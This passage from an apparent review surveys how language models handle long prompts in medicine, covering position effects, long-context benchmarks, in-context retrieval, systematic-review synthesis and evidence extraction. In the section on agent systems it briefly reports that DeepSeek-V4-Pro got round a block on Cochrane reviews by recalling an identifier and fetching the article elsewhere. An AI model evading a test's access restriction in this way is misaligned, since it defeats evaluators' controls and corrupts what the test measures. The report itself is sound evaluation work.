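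A crucial clinical fact, such as a penicillin allergy, may take up a single line in a long chart. In *Lost in the Haystack*, Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the gold document, the one containing the answer, affects how well models use it. Their biomedical questions included which gene lies nearest to a particular genetic variant. The shortest gold document was a sentence giving the answer. The longest also contained a database query and the rows it returned. The distractors were about 20,000 tokens of documents on related topics, retrieved by a real search system.

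With the short gold document, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 94 per cent when the document was at the start and 33 per cent when it was near the end. With the long one, the score fell from 84 to 65 per cent. Averaged over all positions, GPT-4o scored 77 per cent with the short document and 98 per cent with the long one. Both models scored at least 96 per cent when given either gold document without distractors, so they could understand the short version.

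Length may not be the only reason for the difference. The long document repeated the answer in the database rows, giving the model more than one chance to find it. The long document also made up a larger share of the prompt, as Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a recent model had a position gap of 61 points on a biomedical task in this experiment, far more than Li and colleagues' results would suggest.

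Bianchi and colleagues found an advantage only for information at the start of the prompt, which is also at odds with the other studies. Their prompts filled about 2 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's million-token window, and from the results of Veseli and colleagues one would expect an advantage at both ends when so little of the window is filled. Placing the most important document last might therefore help with one model and task and hurt with another.

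### What to expect from a clinical prompt

If an English prompt contains one relevant passage among a few thousand tokens of unrelated text, the passage's position will probably lower the score of a model with more than about 8 billion parameters by no more than 2 or 3 points. Smaller models may lose considerably more, which matters to hospitals that choose them to fit their own hardware. Thinking mode may reduce the loss further, but the direct evidence for document questions comes from only two models.

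Finding a fact in a patient's record is harder than finding one in a set of random passages, because the notes mention the same person, diagnoses and drugs. Clinicians also often copy text from one note to the next, so an outdated dose can look almost identical to the current one. Bianchi and colleagues' test resembles a patient's record more than Li and colleagues' does, because its distractors were related to the question. But none of the studies here changed only the similarity of the distractors in a recent model, so it is unknown how much of the difference between 2 points and 61 is due to similarity.

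The worst position for evidence in a prompt seems to depend on how much of the context window the prompt fills. The first place to check for missed evidence is the middle when the prompt fills less than half the window, and the start when the window is nearly full. In a chronological record, the start contains the oldest entries, such as the original reaction behind an allergy warning.

When an answer depends on many facts, they can't all be moved to a favourable position, so the relevant measure is how many the model finds. A model with a position gap of half a point, like Gemini 1.5 Flash in the table task, can still miss more than one entry in six.

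## How long-context models compare as prompts grow

A model's effective context, the longest prompt on which it performs well enough, depends on the task and the user's standard. The table shows how Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored on three tests in *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026). Scores are percentages, and lengths are in tokens.

| Test | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
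|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recall | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| GraphWalks | 75.1 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 42.7 |
| MRCR, four needles | 91.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

If a user requires a score of 70 per cent, the model's effective context is at least 128,000 tokens for simple recall, 64,000 for GraphWalks and 32,000 for MRCR. At 80 per cent, the effective context for MRCR drops to 8,000 tokens, and the model scores too low on GraphWalks at every length.

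Like needle tests and the key-value task from 2023, the simple recall tests only require a model to find a string and copy it. The leading models score close to the maximum even at 512,000 tokens, so these tests no longer separate them. The tests also miss large differences among open models. At 128,000 tokens, a 2025 version of Qwen3-30B scored 98.5 per cent on recall, almost level with Gemma, but 26.7 on MRCR and 14.0 on GraphWalks.

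### What the harder tests ask

OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) hides two, four or eight near-identical needles in a long invented conversation. Typically, the user asks for eight poems about the same animal, with many other requests in between, then asks the model to reproduce the third poem. The model can't find the right poem by matching words, because all eight requests match. A clinician who asks about the third of eight chest X-ray reports in a chart poses the same problem, so a hospital that wants to use a model to answer questions about long records should look at this score before any needle-in-a-haystack score.

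GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, replaces prose with a long list of links. If the list includes A → B, A → C, B → D and C → E, and the question asks for every point exactly two links from A, the answer is D and E. The model loses marks for omitting points and for including wrong ones. The names are meaningless, so the test measures whether a model can connect scattered facts without help from medical knowledge.

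In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) built a similar test from real citations among scientific papers published since April 2026. The prompt contains the papers' descriptions and reference lists. One task is to determine whether a chain of citations, followed in either direction, connects two of the papers. When the chain had 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing, mostly because they answered no. When asked how many papers a chain could reach, four of the eight models tested never gave the right number. Asking for more reasoning effort did not reliably help.

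Few clinical questions involve a chain of 16 citations, and accuracy was better on shorter chains. But a reviewer who asks whether a guideline's claim ultimately rests on a particular trial could still get a confident but wrong "no" because the model stopped searching too early.

AA-LCR, from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions that require reasoning across documents. A question of this kind might supply reports from several companies and ask for the profit of the one whose income fell by a stated percentage. The model has to identify the company from one passage and find its profit in another. A reviewer poses a similar question when asking for the dropout rate in the trial that excluded patients with kidney disease.

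AA-LCR is probably the closest of these tests to reading a stack of papers. But it has only 100 questions, so a score of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and a lead of a few points means little to a buyer. The documents also come at a fixed length, so the score doesn't measure how quickly a model's performance declines as more papers are added.

### Twenty-six models, up to a million tokens

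*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compares 26 models on 6,438 items. Three of its tests cover basic skills: MRCR with eight needles, GraphWalks, and a task that requires combining facts from across the prompt. Four cover applications: finding the passages that answer a question, learning from labelled examples, understanding software code, and remembering long conversations. The researchers ran these seven tests at lengths that double from about 8,000 tokens to a million, except for the code test, which starts at 32,000. They also ran AA-LCR and LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test, at their original lengths.

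For each of the seven tests, they summarised the scores as the area under the curve of score against length:

AUC = Σ [ℓ(i+1) − ℓ(i)] × [s(i) + s(i+1)] / 2, divided by ℓ(n) − ℓ(0)

Here ℓ(0) to ℓ(n) are the tested lengths in order, and s(i) is the score at length ℓ(i). The formula averages the scores at each pair of neighbouring lengths, then weights that average by the number of tokens between them. Because the lengths double, the last interval is by far the widest. In thousands of tokens, its share of the weight is

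(1,024 − 512) / (1,024 − 8) = 0.504

The interval from 256,000 to 512,000 tokens has another 25 per cent of the weight, and everything up to 128,000 has only 12 per cent. An ATLAS score "up to a million" is therefore an average over lengths, with about half the weight on the range above 512,000. The score at a million tokens has only 25 per cent of the weight, because the last interval's weight is split between that score and the one at 512,000. A model that scored 90 at every length up to 512,000 and 30 at a million would still get about 75.

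The overall score combines the mean for basic skills (B), the mean for applications (C) and the mean for the two fixed-length tests (S):

overall score = 3 / (1/B + 1/C + 1/S)

This is a harmonic mean, which a single weak category pulls down more than it would an ordinary average.

The table gives results for eight of the models. The last column gives the mean for prompts longer than 128,000 tokens, calculated by removing the share of lengths up to 128,000 from the million-token average.

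| Model | Overall, up to 128,000 | Overall, up to a million | Relative loss | Basic skills, up to 128,000 | Basic skills, 128,000 to a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% | 89.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% | 86.4 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 72.0 | 63.1 | 12.3% | 76.9 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% | 82.5 | 53.2 |
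| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% | 88.0 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.8 | 25.8% | 69.1 | 43.3 |
| GLM-4.7, thinking off | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% | 43.4 | 13.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on prompts of up to a million. Gemini's lead of 0.7 points is well within the margin of error of about 1.5 points for each model, and Claude's lead of 2 points is borderline. Across all 26 models, the mean relative loss was 24.3 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the low end and GLM-4.7 at the high end.

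These overall losses understate the effect of length, because both columns include the same scores from the fixed-length tests. GPT-5.2 lost 21 per cent overall, but its mean score for basic skills was 38 per cent lower on the longer prompts than on the shorter ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures are 8.5 and 15 per cent.

### Text that fitted and text that did not

On the MRCR retrieval test, GPT-5.2 scored 88.2 on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and 47.3 on prompts of up to a million. The second score includes the shorter prompts, and the mean for prompts above 128,000 tokens alone is about 42. Some of the drop is due to truncation, because Huang and colleagues cut text from the middle of prompts that were too long for a model. GPT-5.2 has a window of 400,000 tokens, so it received less than half of the longest prompts, and the poem it had to reproduce was often missing.

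Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a million-token window, yet its retrieval score fell almost as far, from 85.0 to 49.7. Truncation can explain little of that drop. A larger window might recover some of GPT-5.2's loss, but a Gemini user would need shorter prompts or a model that performs better on long ones.

Score drops just past a model's context limit need the same careful interpretation. Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 200,000-token window, scored 66.4 overall at 128,000 tokens and 54.4 at 256,000. The longer prompt did not fit in the window, so the drop does not show that the model performs poorly near its limit.

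### A ranking for each kind of work

A model's rank depended heavily on the type of task. On prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 ranked third on basic skills but twelfth on applications, while Kimi K2.6 ranked eighteenth on basic skills and sixth on applications. When the range was extended to a million tokens, GLM-5's score for finding relevant passages fell by 81 per cent, but its score for learning from labelled examples did not fall.

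For a team that reviews medical literature, the passage-finding test is the most relevant part of ATLAS. The model has to search a large collection for the passages that answer a question, and it gets no credit for an item unless it finds every required one. GPT-5.2's score on this test fell from 74.9 to 30.5, a drop that a good overall score could easily obscure.

Thinking mode seemed to protect against length. Eleven of the 15 models that used it had an overall loss of less than 25 per cent, whereas losses without it ranged from 19.8 to 60.5 per cent. But the two groups contain mostly different models. Three models appear in both, which allows a fairer comparison:

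| Model | Loss with thinking | Loss without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27% | 32% |
| GLM-5 | 31% | 25% |

All three models scored higher with thinking mode in both ranges, but two of them lost a larger share of their score with it. The milder decline in the thinking group may therefore be due more to which models are in it than to thinking itself.

### Ten thousand documents in one prompt

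With a million-token window, a user could skip the search step, put a whole library in the prompt and ask the model which document answers the question. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried this with a 600-million-parameter model that they trained for the task on prompts of 256 documents each. They tested it on prompts of up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, including many distractors that closely matched the questions.

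On questions from web searches, the language model identified the right document 95.8 per cent of the time when there were 500 to choose from. A conventional search program built on the same base model scored 95.5 per cent. With 5,000 documents, the language model scored 18.8 per cent and the search program 38.5 per cent. With 10,000, the language model scored 0.2 per cent and the search program 20.2 per cent.

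The researchers traced the collapse to dilution of attention. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. In a simplified example with one token per document, suppose the right document's attention score is 7 points higher than every other document's. Its weight among *N* documents is

w = e^7 / (e^7 + N − 1)

This gives 0.69 for 500 documents but only 0.10 for 10,000.

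One remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of *N*. In the example, going from 500 to 10,000 documents raises that factor by 48 per cent, which widens the 7-point lead to 10.4 and brings the right document's weight back up to 0.76. Gollapudi and colleagues combined this change with another, in which some layers attend to only a selection of the documents. Together, they raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2 to 20.0 per cent, which matched the search program.

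Results from a model this small are weak evidence of how accurate a leading commercial model would be. The measure is also strict, because it counts only the first choice, while a practical search step would forward dozens of candidates. A million-token window alone is not a reason for a buyer to give up a search step. The case for giving it up is stronger where ordinary search does badly. On a test designed to be hard for conventional search programs, the modified model found the right document 13.5 per cent of the time and the search program 2.9 per cent.

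### Keeping track of changes

A patient's record may not contain a complete list of their current treatment. If the notes record only that a doctor started one drug, stopped another and halved the dose of a third, the reader has to apply each change in order. Yen and colleagues call this state tracking, and six of the twelve datasets in LEAPS test it. In the simplest, the prompt describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls hidden under them, and lists a long series of swaps. The model has to give the final positions of the balls on one table. Others involve piles of coins, orders in a market and edits to software.

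At 512,000 tokens, the leading commercial models often did no better than a simple guess on the cups, coins and market tests. For the coins, the guess was that nothing had changed since the start. These models had near-perfect recall at this length, so they could find any single change but could not reliably combine thousands of them.

Scores on short prompts did not predict which of three leading models would do best on long ones. Across the six state-tracking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were almost level at 8,000 tokens, each about 2 standard deviations above the average for all models and lengths. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.3 standard deviations above that average, Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.8 above and Gemini 3.5 Flash was 0.5 above.

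The other six datasets test pattern learning, in which the model infers a tendency from many examples and uses it to make a prediction. In one, the model sees a chess player's past games and predicts that player's next move. Some models improved at moderate prompt lengths, but scores usually fell in the end, even though longer prompts contain more examples to learn from. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell only from 1.6 to 1.2 standard deviations above average between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, a smaller drop than on state tracking. A clinician who adds ten years of glucose readings to improve a forecast should therefore check that the extra years help.

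More reasoning did not solve the problem. Some open models in thinking mode used up their whole token allowance writing out swaps one by one and never reached an answer. Others settled on a false pattern after two examples. Raising the allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it again to 32,000 helped little or not at all.

The researchers told the models not to solve the state-tracking tests with code, although a few lines of code could track the cups perfectly. The scores therefore underestimate what a model with software tools could do. The results also suggest that a hospital would be safer having ordinary software work out the current medication list from structured prescriptions and give the result to the model.

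Yen and colleagues published these results in October 2026. Neither LEAPS nor ATLAS covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, so a buyer cannot use the benchmarks' rankings to choose among those models. The benchmarks can still help a buyer decide which scores to request from a developer, and at what prompt lengths.

### Tests with medical text

The earliest benchmark for long medical prompts, *MedOdyssey* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and several other models on ten datasets, with prompts of 4,000 to 200,000 tokens. In one needle test, models answered questions about recent facts hidden in English clinical guidelines. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed with length, from 81 per cent at 4,000 tokens to 80 per cent at 128,000.

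GPT-4o did much worse on harder tasks. When the researchers scattered a series of counts through the English text, it reported the full series correctly in only 9 of 28 trials. It matched English medical phrases to the right entries in a long list of standard terms 42 per cent of the time. For a hospital that wants to code adverse events from free text, this matching result matters far more than the needle score.

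The main scores required an exact match in a set format. Many open models got zero because they could not produce that format after a long prompt, so their zeros are weak evidence of how well they read it. The models are also too old for their scores to guide a purchase.

The design is still useful. Fan and colleagues gave every model the same text at each length and left out lengths that a model could not accept, so their comparisons avoid the truncation that complicates the ATLAS results. A hospital could repeat the method with its own guidelines and newly invented facts.

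More recent models have been tested on LongHealth, a set of 400 questions that require a model to extract facts from fictional patients' documents or put events in order. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, May 2026) includes it among 30 medical benchmarks and reports results for models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The mean score across models was 82.9 per cent on one version of the task and 80.2 per cent on the other, which put LongHealth among the easiest benchmarks in the collection.

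Models with more than 40 billion parameters that could run on a single server averaged about 87 per cent correct, while those with fewer than 7 billion averaged between 57 and 70. A hospital that chose one of these smaller models to suit its own hardware could therefore expect it to get 30 to 43 per cent of such questions wrong. That error rate is a good reason to reject a small model before testing it on longer prompts.

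A high score on LongHealth is much less informative, because each case has only 5,090 to 6,754 words, or about 6,800 to 9,000 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb. Even the longest case would fill less than 1 per cent of a million-token window and is about as long as the shortest prompts in ATLAS. A model that scores 87 per cent can probably read a thick discharge file, but the score is almost no evidence of how it would handle a decade of notes.

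## Answering questions from many medical papers at once

Even when a set of papers fits in the context window, a model has to find the relevant results, keep track of which study each came from and weigh them against one another. Systematic reviews offer a good test of this because experts have already read the papers and published a conclusion. Researchers can give a model the same papers and check whether it reaches the same conclusion.

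### Matching the experts

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) wrote 284 questions based on 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health care evidence. Each question asks whether an outcome, such as stroke, is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or that there is too little data. It receives the studies behind the review's conclusion but not the review itself. Of the 329 studies, 114 were provided as full text and the rest as abstracts.

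The researchers tested 24 models. DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate, with 62.4 per cent of its answers matching the review, and GPT-4.1 scored 60.4 per cent. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of studies. Even on questions with a single study, no model reached 60 per cent, so combining papers can't be the only difficulty. One such question was whether testing schoolchildren's contacts daily, instead of isolating them for ten days, changed the rate of coronavirus infection. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because many test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered that there was no difference. It also relied on figures for symptomatic infections, although the question was about all infections.

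The researchers also had DeepSeek V3 answer each question using one study at a time. When given all the studies together, the model scored 92 per cent on questions where every study alone had led it to the review's answer, and 41 per cent where none had. Part of this gap is automatic, because the two tests are nearly identical for questions with only one study. But the pattern is consistent with the model reporting what studies claim and rarely assessing their quality. Instructing DeepSeek V3 to grade the evidence first lowered its accuracy by nearly 20 points.

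### Did longer sources lower accuracy?

Polzak and colleagues divided the questions into five equal groups by the total length of their sources. Models with 70 to 72 billion parameters fell below 50 per cent accuracy in the group whose sources totalled about 11,000 to 15,000 tokens per question. Models with 32 billion parameters still averaged more than 50 per cent accuracy in the longest group, which started at 15,000 tokens. Models with more than 100 billion parameters showed no consistent decline.

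The choice of models in each group is a more likely explanation than size for why the 70-billion-parameter models seemed to handle length worse than models half their size. All three 32-billion models had windows of at least 32,000 tokens in this experiment. Of the seven larger models, Llama 3.0 and OpenBioLLM had windows of 8,000 tokens and HuatuoGPT-o1 had 16,000. When the sources did not fit, the software gave the model one chunk at a time and asked it to revise its answer after each. In the 11,000-to-15,000 group, at least two of the seven models therefore never received all the evidence at once.

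Most of the drop came from OpenBioLLM and HuatuoGPT-o1, two models with further training on medical material. Both failed to answer in the required format on more than 40 per cent of questions, and the researchers marked those answers wrong.

Even without these models, the comparison would not isolate the effect of length, because each group contains different questions. Longer sources are more likely to include full articles, and their evidence may be harder to judge.

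Another comparison in the study comes closer to isolating the effect of length, because it used the same questions with either full articles or only abstracts. With only abstracts, HuatuoGPT-o1 70B scored 24.8 points higher and DeepSeek R1 scored 4.8 points lower. Abstracts also contain less evidence, so the comparison measures the net effect of changing both length and information. For DeepSeek R1, the benefit of the extra information in full articles apparently outweighed any harm from the extra length.

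Some correct answers may have come from memory, because the reviews were published between 2014 and 2024 and could have been in the models' training data. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search the web for their own evidence, and blocked access to the Cochrane reviews that contained the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still obtained one review by recalling its identifier and using it to fetch the article from another database. With the reviews blocked, the best system scored 0.337 out of 1 on a measure that compares individual facts in its answer with those in the review. That score is not comparable with DeepSeek V3's 62.4 per cent, and these systems also had to find the studies themselves.

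### One paper per prompt, or ten

A meta-analysis pools numerical results from many studies, so someone first has to copy those results into a table. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open model with 235 billion parameters, on this task with 52 papers from medicine, agriculture, environmental science, social science and civil engineering. In one condition, the model received one paper per prompt and combined the results in a later step. In the other, it received all 9 to 11 papers from a field at once.

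Every prompt fitted within both models' context windows. Tan and D'Souza report a length of about 20,000 tokens per field, which is too low for ten full papers. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026), a follow-up with the same collection, gives a far more plausible 107,000 to 176,000 tokens.

The scores combine precision (P), the share of extracted items that are correct, with recall (R), the share of correct items that the model extracted:

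F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table shows average F1 scores across the five fields.

| Task | Qwen3-VL, one paper | Qwen3-VL, all papers | GPT-5.2, one paper | GPT-5.2, all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, sample size or population | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Combinations of these | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Counts and averages of sample sizes | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Variables or statistical methods | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
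| Variables linked to units, methods or results | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Counts and lists of variables and methods | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| All tasks | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Combining all the papers in one prompt halved Qwen3-VL's overall score but lowered GPT-5.2's by only 0.04. Both models lost more on the medical papers, where Qwen3-VL fell from 0.42 to 0.23 and GPT-5.2 from 0.36 to 0.22. The combined prompts filled 41 to 67 per cent of Qwen3-VL's context window and 27 to 44 per cent of GPT-5.2's, which may partly explain the difference between the models.

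Tan and D'Souza write that every field showed a decline, but their figures for GPT-5.2 include a slight rise in agriculture and no change in environmental science. GPT-5.2 also did better with all the papers when it only had to extract basic facts such as the country or sample size.

The decline may be due to the length of the answer rather than the length of the prompt. The nine medical papers report 328 effect sizes, which measure how strongly two variables are related. The model has to write out an average of about 36 of them when given one paper per prompt, but all 328 in one answer when given all nine, and it may stop early or skip some. A test that gave the model all nine papers but asked about only one would separate the effect of reading more from the effect of writing more.

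### Right numbers in the wrong place

The models often found the right variables and numbers but connected them wrongly. When they had to pair variables, 15.5 per cent of their wrong entries had the cause and the outcome reversed. They also often took a real pair of variables and attached a method, condition or effect size from a different analysis. This error accounted for 21.6 per cent of the wrong entries on tasks involving those details even with one paper per prompt, so splitting up the papers doesn't prevent it.

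In an invented trial, people with heart failure receive either a new drug or a placebo. The paper reports a hazard ratio of 0.70 for hospital admission and 0.95 for death. It also reports, from a separate analysis, that poor kidney function at the start predicted admission. A model that reverses the variables would record that admission predicted poor kidney function. A model that attaches the wrong effect size might record 0.70 for death, which turns a 5 per cent reduction in the rate of death into a 30 per cent reduction. A reviewer who checked only whether "0.70" appears in the paper would miss the second mistake.

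Small extraction errors matter more when the extracted values are used in a calculation. If a model extracts each of ten sample sizes correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all ten right only 35 per cent of the time. One wrong value is usually enough to make their average wrong. In the experiment, the models correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants in only 20 per cent of cases, although their F1 score for extracting the sample sizes was 0.66.

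The hardest task was to produce a full record, with both variables, the method, any conditions and the effect size. Both models had an F1 score of 0.00 on it, whether they received one paper or all of them. The exact score is doubtful because it is difficult to reconcile with the average recall of 0.32 to 0.45 that Tan and D'Souza report for the same task elsewhere in the paper. There is better evidence that models have trouble with linked facts in general. In the follow-up, Tan and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and four open models under stricter scoring, and again found that they did much better with single facts than with linked ones. Larger models were not consistently better.

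### Changing the order of the documents

A summary of several trials should reach the same conclusion whichever trial comes first. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested this with trial abstracts from Cochrane reviews. They shuffled the abstracts for each review up to 100 times and used a separate program to judge whether each summary reported a significant treatment effect. For some reviews, the result depended on the order. GPT-4 was more consistent than most of the older models.

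On summaries written by people, the judging program's verdict matched the statistical result only 69 per cent of the time, so some of the apparent reversals may have been changes in wording that the program misjudged.

*Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) shuffled the order of the documents given to several summarising models and found no significant change in quality on any dataset except one. The paper suggests that models trained on that dataset may have learned to give earlier documents more weight.

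Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, ran a more controlled experiment on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ma collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral, all of similar length. The model summarised each set six times, once for each possible order of the articles. Ma instructed it to write a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly.

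Summaries scored as closer in meaning to the first article than to the second or third, by 0.02 to 0.04 points. Position explained 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in scores. Scores for the second and third articles did not differ, so the model showed a primacy effect but no recency effect. Two other measures, one of shared wording and one of factual consistency, showed no significant effect of position.

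This finding from news articles is weak evidence about medical summaries. A summary can resemble the first article more closely because it shares more of that article's emphasis, even if its conclusion is unaffected. Opinionated news also leaves more room for emphasis than trials with numerical results. However, a model that gave more weight to the first of several conflicting trials could mislead a reader even if every sentence was accurate. Reviewers can easily check for this by generating the summary twice, with the trials in opposite orders.

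### From 5 abstracts to 200

A search step usually selects the papers a model receives, and a longer list of results is more likely to include the relevant ones. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains from a longer list. They collected 422 published meta-analyses and a library of 140,585 articles. For each research question, a search program retrieved abstracts from the library, and a model wrote a report listing the studies it would include. The researchers then compared this list with the one in the published meta-analysis.

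On a subset of 12 meta-analyses, GPT-5.4 received between 5 and 200 abstracts, or 1,900 to 88,000 tokens of text. Over that range, the share of relevant studies that appeared in the prompt rose from 33.4 to 91.0 per cent, but the share that appeared in the final report rose only from 17.5 to 36.5 per cent. The share in the final report was about 40 per cent with 100 abstracts, so adding another 100 seemed to do more harm than good, although with only 12 meta-analyses a difference that small could easily be chance.

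Xie and colleagues used a larger set of 86 meta-analyses to test whether the length of the prompt or the position of the relevant abstracts could explain the problem. In one version of the prompt, they put all the relevant abstracts first, including any that the search had missed, and in another they removed everything else.

| What GPT-5.4 received | Relevant studies in the prompt | Relevant studies in the report | Precision of the report's list |
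|---|---|---|---|
| 200 abstracts, in search order | 91.7% | 48.4% | 76.5% |
| 200 abstracts, relevant ones first | 100% | 48.6% | 77.0% |
| Relevant abstracts only | 100% | 48.0% | 90.7% |

Neither change helped the model include more of the relevant articles. These questions had an average of 19.5 relevant articles, so removing the rest would have cut the prompt from about 88,000 tokens to fewer than 9,000. The model still left out half of the relevant articles. In eight cases it listed none, although every abstract in the prompt was relevant.

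Most of the loss therefore seems to come from how the model selects studies or writes its report. It may have applied the inclusion criteria too strictly, or the abstracts may have lacked the details needed to apply them. It also tended to write short lists, averaging 10.2 studies in the standard condition, although the instructions set no limit. When the relevant abstracts were at the front, taking the first 12 abstracts would have found 74.4 per cent of the relevant studies.

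The result is limited evidence about the effect of position because the search program had already put more than half of the relevant abstracts in the first 20 places, so moving the rest forward was a modest change. The researchers never put the relevant abstracts in the middle or at the end, where a model might have used them less well.

### A small model with four full papers

Abstracts leave out much of what a reviewer needs, so full papers are a more demanding test. In *AI-Assisted Cross-Study Synthesis in Genome Editing*, dos Santos (2026) gave a small model (1.5 billion parameters) four papers on predicting how well the gene-editing tool CRISPR will work at a given site. Each of the 30 multiple-choice questions required information from at least two of the papers.

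The model answered 16 of 30 questions correctly with no text, 18 with about 2,000 tokens of retrieved passages and 21 with all four papers. The study reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between retrieval and full text, but that figure comes from repeating each test five times and getting identical scores, which adds no new questions. With a net gain of 3 questions, a question-by-question comparison cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so the difference could easily be chance.

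The questions may also have been easier than intended. According to the methods section, dos Santos discarded any question that the model could answer without the papers. Yet the model then correctly answered 53 per cent of the remaining questions without the papers, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options.

The full-text condition also used an unusual method, because the papers exceeded the model's normal window of 32,000 tokens and ordinary attention over that much text needed more memory than the server had. The software extended the window and calculated attention for only a random sample of token pairs, repeating the sampling 30 times to cover about 60 per cent of the text.

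A second test asked for contradictions and missed connections between the papers. Dos Santos had identified three. The small model found none of them with retrieval and two with a version of the full-text method that took 2.7 hours. With more random samples, it found none and attributed one paper's models to another paper. Google's Gemini, given the same text, found all three in 17 seconds. Three items are too few to rank the methods, but a contradiction between two papers is easy to miss if the search step returns only one side of it.

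### Moving one paper at a time

None of these studies varied only the position of one full clinical paper in a prompt containing many. Ma's design is the closest, but it used three short news articles and measured resemblance rather than whether answers were correct. Xie and colleagues used medical research but moved groups of abstracts, and only to the front.

Testing models on full papers would also require more careful questions than testing them on short passages. A trial's main result usually appears in the abstract, the results section, a table and the discussion, so a model that misses one mention can still find another. But a count of a rare side effect may appear in only one row of one table. If position matters for full papers, it will probably matter most for facts like these, so a test that uses only questions about main results could miss the effect. For now, a reviewer who puts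 the most important trial first is relying mainly on experiments with much shorter documents.

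## Position and length effects in patient records

One study, *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026), reports a middle effect in patient records. It tested how well models answered clinicians' questions about real records. Accuracy was 59.5 per cent when the answer lay in one part of the patient's history and 37.6 per cent when it lay in another. This 21.9-point gap is about as large as the drop Liu and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the evidence that position caused it is much weaker.

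### Ten bands of a patient's history

The questions come from the dataset described in *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023). Fifteen clinicians wrote instructions they would like to give an AI assistant, such as a request to summarise a patient's asthma care. The researchers matched these instructions to 276 real records, and clinicians wrote reference answers for 303 of the instructions. Clinicians then judged answers from six model variants: GPT-4 in three set-ups, two sizes of Vicuna, and MPT-7B-Instruct.

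Basu searched each record for the reference answer and recorded its position on the timeline, from 0 per cent for the earliest event to 100 per cent for the latest. This worked for 270 patient-question pairs, but the analysis has 366 rows per model. The extra 96 rows are probably repeats, since Fleming and colleagues had three clinicians review 50 of the pairs, and counting 48 pairs three times would give exactly 366 rows.

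Basu then divided the timeline into ten equal bands and scored the models' answers against the references. Values such as laboratory results had to match exactly. For free text, the score was the number of words the two answers shared, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If the reference is "lisinopril 10 mg daily" and a model writes "yes, the patient takes lisinopril 10 mg daily", the answer is right but scores only 50 per cent.

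Accuracy was highest between 20 and 30 per cent of the way along the timeline and lowest between 70 and 80 per cent. Neither position fits a lost-in-the-middle effect. Basu defines the middle as 30 to 70 per cent, so the least accurate band falls outside it. Average accuracy was 2.0 points lower in the middle (43.2 per cent) than elsewhere (45.2 per cent).

Basu also warns that 67.8 per cent of the answers lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the timeline, where accuracy is supposedly low. That range covers 80 per cent of the timeline, so it holds fewer answers than it would if they were spread evenly. It also includes the band with the highest accuracy.

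### How large a gap chance would give

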